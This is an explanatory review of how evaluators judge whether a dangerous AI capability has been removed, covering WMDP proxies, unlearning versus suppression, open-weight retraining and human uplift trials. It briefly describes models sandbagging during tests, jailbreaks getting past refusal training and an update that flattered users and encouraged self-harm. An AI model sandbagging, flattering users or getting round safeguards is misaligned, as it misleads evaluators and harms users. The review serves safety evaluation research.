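# Measurable proxies and real hazard: how to judge whether a dangerous AI capability is gone

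## What does it mean to say that a dangerous capability is gone?

A large language model generates text using billions of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training the model on enormous quantities of writing, including virology papers and security manuals. The model can then help a student through a lab course, but it may also help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not exclude the possibility of such harmful help. Anthropic, for instance, had found no definitive evidence that its model Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's danger thresholds, but could not rule out that further testing would find some.

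Developers respond by trying to remove such capabilities from their models, or to keep models from acquiring them. When a model then scores low on a test, concluding that the capability is gone assumes both that the test is relevant to the danger and that the model lacks the ability rather than merely not showing it.

### Why evaluators use stand-ins

We want to know how large the hazard is, meaning how much real-world harm people, or a model acting alone, could do with the model's capability. Measuring this directly would mean giving the model to volunteers and seeing whether they produced a working pathogen. That would raise ethical problems as well as legal ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers who study AI help with weapons development, or who publish their findings, risk violating national security laws and the treaties that ban biological and chemical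 weapons. Governments also often classify the relevant data.

A written exam on real weapons knowledge would be dangerous too. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a dataset of truly sensitive information would make attackers more capable. They instead wrote WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public multiple-choice test on neighbouring knowledge.

Evaluators use proxies, which are safe, measurable stand-ins for the hazard. A proxy can be a set of exam questions, a simulated break-in on a practice network, or laboratory work such as culturing low-risk bacteria. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, advises teams that try to break a model's safeguards to pick proxy tasks at least as easy as achieving the harmful outcome. If a team cannot do the easier task with the model's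 help, it probably cannot do the harder one either. Failing a proxy that is harder than the real task would not show that the real task is out of reach. But nobody has run the real task, so the comparison of difficulty rests on expert judgement.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose supporting that judgement with data. Researchers would first check that performance on a proxy predicts performance on similar but distinct tasks, and only then extend the result to the task of concern. The paper suggests an out-of-sample R² above 0.25 as an example threshold, meaning that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in results on the other tasks. This threshold is modest, and researchers would still have to extrapolate from tasks that people can safely perform to one that they cannot.

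### From a score to actual damage

A test score is linked to harm by four steps: the score reflects what the model knows, that knowledge gives somebody useful help, the help leads to a completed task, and the completed task causes damage. Each step can hold or fail independently of the others.

A test score can overstate what a model knows, for example when the test questions were in its training text. It can also understate a model's ability, because evaluators may not have tried hard enough to bring out its best performance (a process called elicitation) and because models can "sandbag", or hold back some of their ability during a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes cases in which outsiders reportedly got more cyber capability out of a model than its pre-release tests had measured, by giving it better software tools.

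Li and colleagues warn that a model with a high WMDP score is not necessarily unsafe, even if the score accurately reflects its knowledge, since it may be unable to reason from separate facts to the right sequence of steps. Conversely, a model that lacks the knowledge can still help a user who supplies the relevant documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on text from which they had removed material on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The models lacked the knowledge but could use it when the experimenters placed it in the prompt.

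Help only matters, moreover, if the person could not have got it elsewhere. Researchers call the difference uplift: how much more people achieve with the model than with the best alternative they already have. Vaccaro and colleagues express it as a ratio,

U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people without it),

so that U = 1 means no uplift and U = 5 means that people do five times as well. When people without the model achieve nothing and people with it achieve something, the ratio becomes infinite, and the paper treats that as a flag for the most serious case, a person who has gained an ability they did not have at all.

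Much of the disagreement about biology is over whether good advice is enough to get the work done. One study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology lab protocols. But some experts argue that novices still face obstacles in obtaining equipment and regulated materials and in carrying out complex procedures. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) therefore distinguishes knowledge-based uplift, which shows up in plans and written protocols, from "real uplift" in the lab, and found few public, systematic attempts to measure real uplift.

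A test of a dangerous capability may leave out laboratory work entirely. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developer compared novices who used the model with novices who used Kimi K3, an existing model, on planning the reconstruction of a virus. The developer acknowledges that the trial did not capture laboratory skill, access to materials, or whether the protocols would work. It also concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the sample was too small to support that conclusion and included one marked outlier. A result without statistical significance may only mean that the trial was too small to detect an effect. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want claims of safety to rest on equivalence tests, which check whether the effect lies inside limits that researchers set beforehand.

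Even a completed task may not cause damage. NIST advises developers to consider the limits on physical resources and how well society is prepared to defend itself. For instance, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders. The same capability can therefore become more or less hazardous from one year to the next without any change in the model. In cyber attacks, there may be fewer steps between capability and damage, because a model that acts alone does not need to explain anything to a person.

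The early breaks are the worrying ones for a claim that a capability is *gone*, because a model can score low and still have knowledge that the test missed, or be able to help without that knowledge. The later breaks mostly make a high score less alarming than it looks.

### Removal and suppression

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use a harmless example, the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose a developer trains a model further to make it forget this fact, then asks for the year again. The model now says that it does not know, or answers 1949.

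The new training could have either suppressed the year or removed it. If the year is suppressed, the weights still contain it, and the training only keeps it out of the answer. 1948 may come back when somebody turns the question into a multiple-choice item, asks it in another language, or retrains the model on the founding years of *other* organisations. Removal means that nothing in the weights favours 1948 over 1949 (Deeb and Roger build their formal definition on this idea), so the model can only guess, however the question is worded. In ordinary use, though, the two models may give exactly the same answers.

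*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) explains how a model can retain a fact without expressing it. The paper divides the model into a "backbone", which turns the user's question into internal patterns of numbers, and a "decoder", which turns those patterns into words. It derives an upper limit on how much information about the fact reaches the output, and training can push this limit very low by making the decoder insensitive to the fact. It also derives a lower limit on how much information stays in the internal patterns, which depends only on the backbone. Changing only the decoder therefore leaves the information in the backbone intact. By the same reasoning, a method that reworked the backbone could remove more of that information.

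*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a middle grade between suppression and true forgetting, in which the internal knowledge is weaker but not entirely absent. In the survey, the grade needed depends on the attacker. Suppression can be an adequate defence against someone who can only type ordinary questions, but only true forgetting would hold against someone who has the model's weights. The survey describes true forgetting as an unsolved problem for large models.

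A developer cannot just delete a dangerous fact from a model. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that, unlike a database, a model has no identifiable place that holds one fact and nothing else. The cleanest remedy is to train a new model from scratch without the documents in question, but this takes out only the documents. In the paper's example, a model that never saw a phone number may still produce it, given what it has learned about other phone numbers and about numbers in general. Bogen and colleagues use "removal" for taking away the effect of particular training data. The standard for a dangerous capability is stricter: the knowledge or skill must not be in the weights at all, whether the model learned it from those data or inferred it from others.

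### What developers do to reduce a capability

The most common safeguard is refusal training, in which a developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests. It isn't meant to remove the dangerous knowledge, which stays in the weights, and users who find the right wording (a "jailbreak") can get at it. O'Brien and colleagues quote a finding by Jain and colleagues (2023) that retraining of this general kind typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and rarely changes the abilities underneath.

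Filters are separate programs, often AI models themselves, that screen what users type and what the model returns. They leave the model itself unchanged, so by design they suppress a capability rather than remove it. Bogen and colleagues note that a filter has to recognise a subject to block it, so the complete system will contain information about the subject even if the main model does not.

Unlearning is further training of a finished model, meant to take out chosen knowledge and leave the rest intact. The developer starts from the base model, the model as it was before unlearning, and prepares two bodies of material: a forget set, which the model should lose, and a retain set, which it should keep. One simple recipe, among those that Deeb and Roger tested, is to minimise

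Loss = −Loss(forget set) + α · Loss(retain set).

The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, and normal training lowers it. The minus sign reverses this for the forget set, so the model gets worse at predicting it. The second term protects the retain set with a strength α that the developer chooses. When α is zero, nothing protects the retain set, and *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) describes such reversed training as unstable in large models and prone to damaging unrelated abilities. Another method scrambles the model's internal activity on dangerous text and preserves it on harmless text.

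Unlearning methods may aim to remove a capability or only to suppress it. The survey *SoK* (2025) puts the two kinds in separate categories and treats suppression as more practical, because true removal often requires changing all of a model's parameters. Some techniques called unlearning leave the original weights unchanged. In one that Lizzo and Heck describe, the developer trains a second model on the forget set and subtracts its predictions from the main model's as the main model answers. Removing the second model restores everything that was suppressed.

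Whether a capability is gone also depends on which model is meant. Li and colleagues suggest that a company serve the unlearned version to the public and the base model to approved users such as virologists and security professionals. The capability would then be missing only from the public version.

In data filtering, the developer takes documents on a dangerous subject out of the training data before training, so that the model never learns it. There is nothing to remove from the model, but the aim is the same as that of removal, which is to have weights that don't contain the knowledge. Deeb and Roger considered it impractical to filter the data and repeat the training, given the size of the datasets. A year later O'Brien and colleagues built a filter that used less than 1% of the computing power of the training run. The two judgements are compatible because filtering adds little computation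 for a developer who is about to train a model anyway, while a developer who has already trained one would have to repeat the training, which takes far more.

Finally, a developer can leave out targeted training, such as practice on hacking exercises, that would sharpen a particular skill. This is not removal either, because the model keeps whatever it learned from its general training.

### Why open weights raise the stakes

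Suppressing a dangerous capability may be enough for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, because users get the model with its filters in place, and the developer can watch for misuse and correct mistakes. OpenAI, for example, went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outsiders found that the April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download. The model is downloaded more than three million times a month, and OpenAI cannot withdraw the copies.

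Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch off its filters and retrain it. O'Brien and colleagues call this freedom the "defining challenge" of open-weight safety. Evaluators therefore have to ask what anyone could turn the model into, whereas for a closed model they can ask what it does for its users. For this reason, the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes malicious retraining in any worst-case assessment.

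Even a removed capability can be restored, since Casper and colleagues concede that a determined person can undo any safeguard by training the model enough on enough data. But removal can make the capability harder to restore. If the year is only suppressed, some retraining on other organisations' founding dates may be enough to bring back 1948, whereas if the weights do not contain the year, the person has to supply it. That is trivial for a date but could be a serious obstacle for a large body of specialist knowledge. Casper and colleagues think the most a practical defence can achieve is to make retraining sufficiently burdensome.

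This applies to closed models too. Some companies let customers retrain a model through an online service, and thieves could steal the weights, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed public case as of December 2025. According to the same report, the best open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a capability that one company blocks with filters today may well appear soon in a model that anyone can download.

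Any claim that a capability is gone therefore raises three questions. Does a lower proxy score mean that people could do less harm? Does a low score show that the capability is absent, or only that nobody has managed to elicit it? And what should evaluators do when a capability they had judged to be gone returns, or when two measures of the same hazard conflict?

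## How is a harmless test made to stand for a hazard, and what do its scores measure?

Written exams are the easiest proxies to run, since a computer can put thousands of questions to a model and mark the answers without human help. When Li and colleagues published WMDP in March 2024, governments and AI companies already had tests for dangerous capabilities, but they kept them private and built them around a few specific scenarios. Outside researchers had no common test for comparing ways of removing a capability until WMDP, which O'Brien and colleagues describe as widely used for testing safeguards. WMDP quickly became less useful for measuring the strongest models. GPT-4 answered 81.6% of the biology questions correctly in the original paper, which left little room to tell better models apart.

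### Questions that sit close to dangerous knowledge

Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels of hazard: green, yellow and red. Green knowledge is general, such as the fact that ransomware is a type of malware. Yellow knowledge is specialised, such as expert virology or the reverse engineering of software. It has many legitimate uses, but an attacker would need it too. Red knowledge concerns the attack itself, such as how to bring down a power grid. Every WMDP question tests yellow knowledge. Li and colleagues aim to reduce the red hazard by measuring and removing yellow knowledge, while keeping as much green knowledge as possible.

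For this plan to work, yellow knowledge has to be connected to red knowledge, and the authors rely on three kinds of connection:

- **Precursors** are things a person has to know first. Research into enhancing pathogens is a precursor to developing new viruses, so the authors expect a model that unlearns the former to lose much of the latter as well.
- **Neighbours** lie next to the dangerous knowledge within the same topic. Questions about chemical synthesis range from harmless to very sensitive, so the authors wrote questions close to the boundary, on the safe side of it.
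- **Components** are parts of a dangerous whole. A cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a way to spread, and the authors ask about such parts separately, preferring those with mainly offensive uses.

These connections differ in strength. A model that lacks a true precursor can't reach the dangerous knowledge by that route. A model that lacks one component may be unable to supply the whole weapon, but a user could find the missing part elsewhere. Neighbours give the weakest support, because the sensitive fact doesn't depend on them. A model that knows one probably knows the other, but only because the same books and papers teach both. Unlearning can break that link by removing the neighbours and leaving the sensitive fact in place.

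To decide what to ask, the authors drew up threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to take. Academics and technical consultants then wrote questions that might come up during those steps, and at least two experts from different organisations checked the quality of each one. The authors dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. In biology and chemistry, two more experts judged every question for sensitivity, and outside lawyers helped assess the whole set against US export controls. The work cost more than $200,000.

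WMDP has two versions, so its reported size varies. The larger version has 4,157 questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. The smaller has 3,668. O'Brien and colleagues used 1,273 biology questions, 247 fewer than in the larger version, so biology accounts for about half of the difference in size. Small differences between the scores in two papers may therefore come from the question sets rather than the models.

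### A check against 122 withheld questions

In their search for sensitive material, the authors found 122 biology questions that they considered too dangerous to publish, and kept them as a private test. If the public questions are a good proxy for more hazardous knowledge, a model should score about the same on both sets, and unlearning should lower both scores together.

Li and colleagues tried this with two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. They tested each model before and after applying CUT, their own unlearning method, which pushes a model's internal activity on dangerous text towards that of a novice. Zephyr's score on the public biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, and Yi's fell from 76.3% to 30.9%; random guessing would give 25%. Each model's accuracy on the private questions was similar to its accuracy on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. Li and colleagues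 concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

This is evidence that unlearning affected the more sensitive knowledge too, not only the sort of question that appears in the public set. But the evidence is thin. It rests on four comparisons, from two models before and after unlearning. Two have high scores and two are close to chance, and almost any pair of tests that unlearning drives down to chance would agree on the second two. The private set also has only 122 questions, so each score on it has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. Finally, the forget set for biology included the papers used to write the WMDP questions. If the private questions came from the same papers, the unlearning was aimed at both sets equally.

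A bigger limitation is that the check shows only that scores on the published questions track scores on more sensitive ones. Li and colleagues cite it elsewhere in the paper as a demonstration that models with lower WMDP scores "are less capable for malicious use", but nobody in the experiment tried to use a model for anything, so it doesn't show whether either set of scores tracks harm.

### What high and low scores are supposed to mean

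Li and colleagues claim that a model with a low score on their test likely lacks the knowledge it would need to help with misuse. They warn that a high score doesn't prove that a model is unsafe.

Mistakenly clearing a model is also worse than mistakenly flagging it. The authors suggest that a score above some threshold could flag a model for closer examination, for example by biosecurity experts who try to get dangerous help out of it. A false alarm wastes some of the developer's effort, but a developer who treats a misleadingly low score as clearance releases a dangerous model.

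Clearing a model because it scored low assumes that it really lacks the yellow knowledge, and that a model without yellow knowledge also lacks red knowledge. Both assumptions are plausible if nobody has trained the model to fail. For example, a small model that can't answer specialist virology questions is unlikely to have more advanced knowledge.

Unlearning makes both less certain, because the developer is working to bring the score down. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats this as a general problem in AI evaluation: a proxy can stop reflecting its target once people optimise for the proxy, which is known in economics as Goodhart's law. WMDP faced this risk from the start, since Li and colleagues designed it both to measure hazardous knowledge and to benchmark methods of removing it. As a precaution, they trained on related papers and never on the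 test questions themselves. They also warn that anyone who relies on WMDP alone after unlearning may get "a false sense of model safety".

The claim about low scores is best treated as a hypothesis. Researchers can test it by asking for the same knowledge in a different form, or by retraining the model and seeing how quickly its score recovers.

### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had to measure things they can't observe directly, such as personality, so they ask whether a test has construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define this as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the thing the test is meant to measure (the "construct"). They reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that 53.4% presented any evidence of construct validity and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical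 tests to compare results. Li and colleagues ran a check, which is more than was done in the almost half of these papers that presented no such evidence.

WMDP is meant to measure the construct of hazardous knowledge, but philosophers of measurement disagree about what it takes for a test to measure a construct. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts. On the causal account, the attribute must exist inside the test-taker, and differences in it must cause differences in the score. On the inferential account, a particular interpretation or use of the score needs justification. On the nomological account, a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs, so a valid test must correlate with other tests as theory predicts.

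Freiesleben favours the nomological account for abilities such as reasoning, because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute. Claims of removal seem to need more than this account provides, because a developer who says that a capability is gone is saying that the loss of knowledge from the weights caused the score to fall. That may be easier to defend for facts than for reasoning. Freiesleben notes that researchers have found internal mechanisms for some narrow items, such as individual places, but not yet for complex abilities.

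The inferential account also explains how the same score can be good evidence for one purpose but poor evidence for another. For example, a WMDP score may be enough to decide which models to examine more closely, but not to decide which are safe to release.

The correlations that the nomological account asks for come in two kinds. Convergent evidence is agreement between tests of the same construct, such as the agreement between WMDP's public and private questions. Discriminant evidence is the absence of strong agreement with tests of something else. Li and colleagues did not present their results in these terms, but they also tested the models on parts of MMLU, a general exam covering 57 academic subjects, so a rough discriminant check is possible. These are Zephyr's scores before and after unlearning in biology and cybersecurity:

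| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5% | 29.3% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9% | 24.9% |
| WMDP chemistry (not a target of unlearning) | 44.2% | 40.5% |
| MMLU college biology | 65.3% | 64.6% |
| MMLU virology | 52.4% | 22.9% |
| MMLU computer security | 63.0% | 50.0% |

Unlearning barely changed the scores for chemistry and college biology, so it did not damage the model across the board. But the score in ordinary virology fell to chance along with the score in hazardous biology. After unlearning, scores on a virology exam for students would have matched scores on the 122 withheld questions nearly as well as WMDP scores did. A fall in the WMDP biology score therefore shows that the model has become worse at answering virology questions, but not that it has lost anything specifically dangerous.

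Two tests can also agree because they have a similar format. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. If benchmarks measure what they are meant to, two reasoning tests should agree with each other more than a reasoning test agrees with a knowledge test, but often they did not. In some cases, benchmarks with the same task structure or scoring format agreed more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests. WMDP's public and private questions share a subject, a format and a team of authors, and two models are too few to separate the effects of these.

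Desai and colleagues also describe a finer comparison that uses answers to individual questions. They fit one statistical model in which a single ability explains each AI system's answers on both tests, and another in which each system has a separate ability for each test. They then check which model better predicts the fifth of the answers they held back. Researchers could apply this method to WMDP and an ordinary virology exam. If the single-ability model predicted the answers as well as the two-ability model, "hazardous knowledge" as WMDP measures it would be hard to distinguish from knowledge of virology.

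Comparisons across models are also hard to interpret because bigger models tend to be better at everything. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the abilities researchers extract from tables of benchmark scores often turn out to be stand-ins for model size. WMDP fits this pattern, since GPT-4, Yi and Zephyr rank in the same order on WMDP biology (81.6%, 76.3% and 65.5%) as on the whole of MMLU (83.4%, 72.9% and 58.5%). Even if WMDP scores correlated with real hazard across many models, the correlation might only show that larger models are more capable in general. Comparing one model before and after unlearning avoids this problem because its size stays the same.

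### Content validity

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes content validity as whether an evaluation covers the full scope of the construct it is meant to measure or only an easily measured part. A driving test that never left the car park, for example, would have poor content validity. *Position* (2025), which treats AI evaluation as a problem of social-science measurement, says that subject experts are often the best judges of content validity.

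WMDP does fairly well in some respects, since experts wrote its questions and organised them by the stages of an attack. The number of questions varies a lot between stages, partly on purpose. In the larger version, 1,455 of the 2,225 cybersecurity questions (65%) concern finding weaknesses and building tools to exploit them, which the WMDP paper singles out because it is often the hardest part of an attack. Only 21 concern gathering information about a target. Of the 412 chemistry questions, 130 test general knowledge and 15 deal with avoiding detection.

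The most important gap is deliberate. The authors left out all red knowledge, along with some areas of biology that they thought unwise to list in public. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the term "construct underrepresentation" for tests that capture only part of what matters. Test designers can normally fix this by adding questions, but here the missing questions were left out because they are dangerous.

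Other gaps come from the format. Li and colleagues concede that WMDP's four-option questions may miss hazards that only appear in longer, end-to-end tasks, and that a fixed set of questions can't keep up as threats change. The first problem is common, since fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

A score of 60% on WMDP doesn't mean that a model knows 60% of what an attacker needs to know, and cutting the score by half doesn't cut the hazard by half. Bean and colleagues recommend drawing questions at random, or at random within categories, from everything a test is supposed to cover, so that the score estimates performance on the whole. WMDP's developers chose their questions by judgement, and they had no complete list of the necessary knowledge to sample from.

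### Criterion validity

The most direct way to validate a test is to compare its scores with the outcome people care about. An employer might check whether applicants who do well on an entrance exam later do well in the job. Measurement theorists call this criterion validity. The evidence is concurrent if researchers measure the outcome at about the same time as the score, and predictive if the outcome comes later.

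The outcome of interest for WMDP is harm, and the nearest safe substitute is how well people perform laboratory or cyber tasks with a model's help. The WMDP paper reports no such evidence. It does respond to the objection that knowledge isn't what holds attackers back, arguing that laboratory automation and outsourcing may make equipment easier to get, and that some kinds of knowledge help people work around shortages of equipment and materials. These are reasons to expect a link between WMDP scores and hazard, but only a comparison with an outside measure could show how strong it is.

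Few AI studies combine technical tests with evaluations centred on people. *Measurement Without Validity* cites a review of 84 academic and industry papers, of which 83% measured technical performance, 30% included some evaluation centred on people, and only 15% did both. Without both measurements in the same study, researchers can't tell whether one predicts the other.

### Guessing from the options

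WMDP scores can rise for reasons other than specialist knowledge. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls the part of a score unrelated to what the test is meant to measure "construct-irrelevant variance". Memorisation is one source. Li and colleagues point out that many of their biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training text, and that a model that has memorised a sentence may answer a question as well as one that understands it.

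O'Brien and colleagues also found, when they audited the 1,273 biology questions, that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% without any knowledge of biology, compared with 25% by chance. Correct answers may tend to be longer because exam writers often have to qualify them to make them strictly true.

The researchers then gave three language models the four options for each question without the question. Llama 3.3 70B chose the correct option 54.67% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.38%, and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. A model could do this by memorising the benchmark during training, but that is unlikely for Llama 3.3, because its stated knowledge cutoff is December 2023, three months before WMDP's release.

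All three models picked the right option for 405 questions, or 31.81% of the set. Blind guessing would have produced about 20 such questions, and models with the same accuracies but independent answers would have produced about 180, so the three models must be picking up many of the same cues. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions and called the remaining 868 the "robust" subset.

The name is fair, but some of the 405 removed questions probably still measure the knowledge they were meant to test, because models use that knowledge to guess the answer from the options alone. For example, if the options are "the heart pumps blood", "the heart digests food", "the heart filters air" and "the heart stores bile", anyone who knows a little anatomy can find the true statement without seeing the question.

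O'Brien and colleagues' own results point the same way. They compared an ordinary model with one of the models they had trained on filtered text. (The figures below are for the weaker of their two main filters.)

| Questions | Ordinary model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.79% | 41.16% |
| The 405 guessable ones | 73.33% | 56.79% |
| The remaining 868 | 43.20% | 33.87% |

Filtering lowered the score on the guessable questions by more than 16 points, which suggests that they test some knowledge of biology. The filtered model kept about two thirds of the ordinary model's margin over chance on these questions, but only about half on the remaining 868, the robust subset. This pattern would be expected if the guessable questions reward both knowledge and test-taking tricks, while the others depend more on knowledge. The robust subset is the better measure for a claim of removal,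 but using it alone discards some real evidence of what the model knows.

### Scoring by letter and scoring by text

A language model doesn't tick a box. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and evaluators have to turn these probabilities into an answer. Li and colleagues show the model the question with all four options, followed by the word "Answer:", and compare the probabilities of the four letters:

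Chosen letter = whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest P(letter | question, all four options).

The alternative is cloze scoring, named after exercises in which students fill in a missing word. The model sees the question without any options. Evaluators run it four times, once for each answer, and measure how probable it finds the words of that answer. For an answer made up of n words w₁, w₂, … wₙ,

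Text score = (1/n) × [log P(w₁ | question) + log P(w₂ | question, w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | question, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)].

The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by n keeps longer answers from being at a disadvantage, since each extra word multiplies the answer's probability by another number below one. Models actually work with "tokens", which are often fragments of words, but the principle is the same.

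A harmless question might ask which gas plants take in to make sugar, with the options (A) oxygen, (B) carbon dioxide, (C) nitrogen and (D) helium. In this invented example, the model gives the letters A to D probabilities of 0.20, 0.55, 0.15 and 0.05, and the remaining 0.05 goes to other text. Letter scoring selects B, which is correct.

For text scoring, suppose that the word after the question has a probability of 0.30 of being "oxygen", 0.25 of being "carbon", 0.10 of being "nitrogen" and 0.01 of being "helium". After "carbon", the probability of "dioxide" is 0.96.

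| Answer | Sum of log probabilities | Words | Text score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | −1.20 | 1 | −1.20 |
| Carbon dioxide | −1.39 − 0.04 = −1.43 | 2 | −0.71 |
| Nitrogen | −2.30 | 1 | −2.30 |
| Helium | −4.61 | 1 | −4.61 |

Text scoring also selects carbon dioxide, because −0.71 is the highest score. Without the correction for length, it would have selected oxygen, since −1.20 is higher than −1.43.

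"Carbon dioxide" is the longest option, so a model with no knowledge of plants could have scored a point under letter scoring if it had learned to favor long options. It couldn't have done this under text scoring, because the options never appear together in its input.

Text scoring also has weaknesses. "Dioxide" is easy to predict after "carbon" whatever the question, so part of the winning score in the example reflects familiarity with the phrase. A model that can answer correctly may also put much of its probability on "CO₂", which leaves less for "carbon dioxide" and makes the score understate the model's ability. Some questions, such as "Which of the following is the best practice?", make no sense without the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to find 197 such questions and excluded them, leaving 1,076 in their cloze subset.

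They then compared several open models on the different versions of the test:

| Model | All questions, by letter | Robust subset, by letter | Cloze subset, by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own unfiltered model (6.9B) | 52.79% | 43.20% | 36.34% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.04% | 52.42% | 36.15% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.32% | 58.29% | 42.94% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.60% | 61.41% | 49.81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.43% | 64.63% | 46.28% |

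Every model scores lower on the corrected subsets, and Llama 3.1 drops 26 points between the first column and the last. Only part of the drop should be attributed to guesswork, because text scoring also removes legitimate help, such as the chance to rule out a clearly wrong option. The order of the models changes too. Llama 3.1 falls behind Tulu-3 when scoring switches from letter to text, and Gemma-3 loses its lead of eight or nine points over O'Brien and colleagues' own model, leaving the two level. At least some of the difference between models on the standard test therefore seems to come from how well they handle multiple-choice questions.

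This raised the possibility that the filtered models scored low only because the filter had removed multiple-choice questions from their training text. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training both an ordinary and a filtered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after screening out anything that might teach hazardous biology. Both models gained about two points on the robust subset and the gap between them stayed almost the same, so unfamiliarity with the format did not explain the filtered model's lower score.

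The shortcuts also affect how to interpret the scores that Li and colleagues reported after unlearning. A model that had lost the relevant facts but kept its test-taking habits should still score well above 25% on the full set of questions, as the filtered model did with 41%. Zephyr and Yi scored only 29.3% and 30.9% after unlearning, well below what anyone could get by choosing the longest answer. Unlearning may have disrupted how these models process any text that resembles hazardous biology, so much that they could no longer compare the options. Li and colleagues also found that the unlearned Yi model produced gibberish when they tried to force it to answer a reworded test question. The comparison isn't conclusive, because it involves different models and slightly different question sets. But a score close to chance may reflect disruption as well as ignorance, and switching from letter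 to text scoring can reverse the conclusion about whether unlearning has worked.

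## How closely do test scores track what people can do with a model?

A written exam tests the model on its own, however carefully evaluators score it, but the hazard depends on what people manage to do with the model's help. The most direct way to measure that is to give the model to one group of people, give another group something else, and compare how well they do.

### Why the comparison group decides the answer

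In its simplest form, uplift is a difference between two success rates:

Uplift = (success rate with the model) − (success rate with the best alternative).

The ratio U that Vaccaro and colleagues use is calculated from the same two rates, but it can give a very different impression. A model that raises success from 1% to 5% has a ratio of 5, and so does one that raises it from 20% to 100%, although the first gain is 4 percentage points and the second is 80. The highest possible ratio also shrinks as the comparison group does better. Ho and Berg (2025) noticed this problem in Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4, which they discuss in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI. The internet group's baseline was 25%, and Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times the baseline, which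 would be 125%. Anthropic had not published the range of the scale, so readers could not tell whether anyone could reach the threshold.

The choice of alternative matters even more. In an invented example, 5% of novices complete a task with textbooks, 30% with a search engine, 35% with last year's AI model and 40% with a new one. The new model's uplift is 35 percentage points over textbooks, 10 over the search engine and 5 over last year's model. The planning trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* used an existing model as its baseline, which suits a developer who wants to know what one more release will add. But if every developer did this, each release might add five points and none would look alarming, even as people's abilities rose a lot over several years. Measuring how much AI has changed the hazard overall requires a comparison group without AI.

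Such groups are getting harder to arrange, since ordinary search engines now put AI summaries above their results.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that would normally block some biological questions.

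The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions. All the materials were low-risk. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task but no protocol, and they had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

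Before the trial, Hong and colleagues had registered their main measure: the share of people who completed all three "core" tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI managed it, and five of the 76 without. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for the separate tasks:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
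|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (preparatory) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

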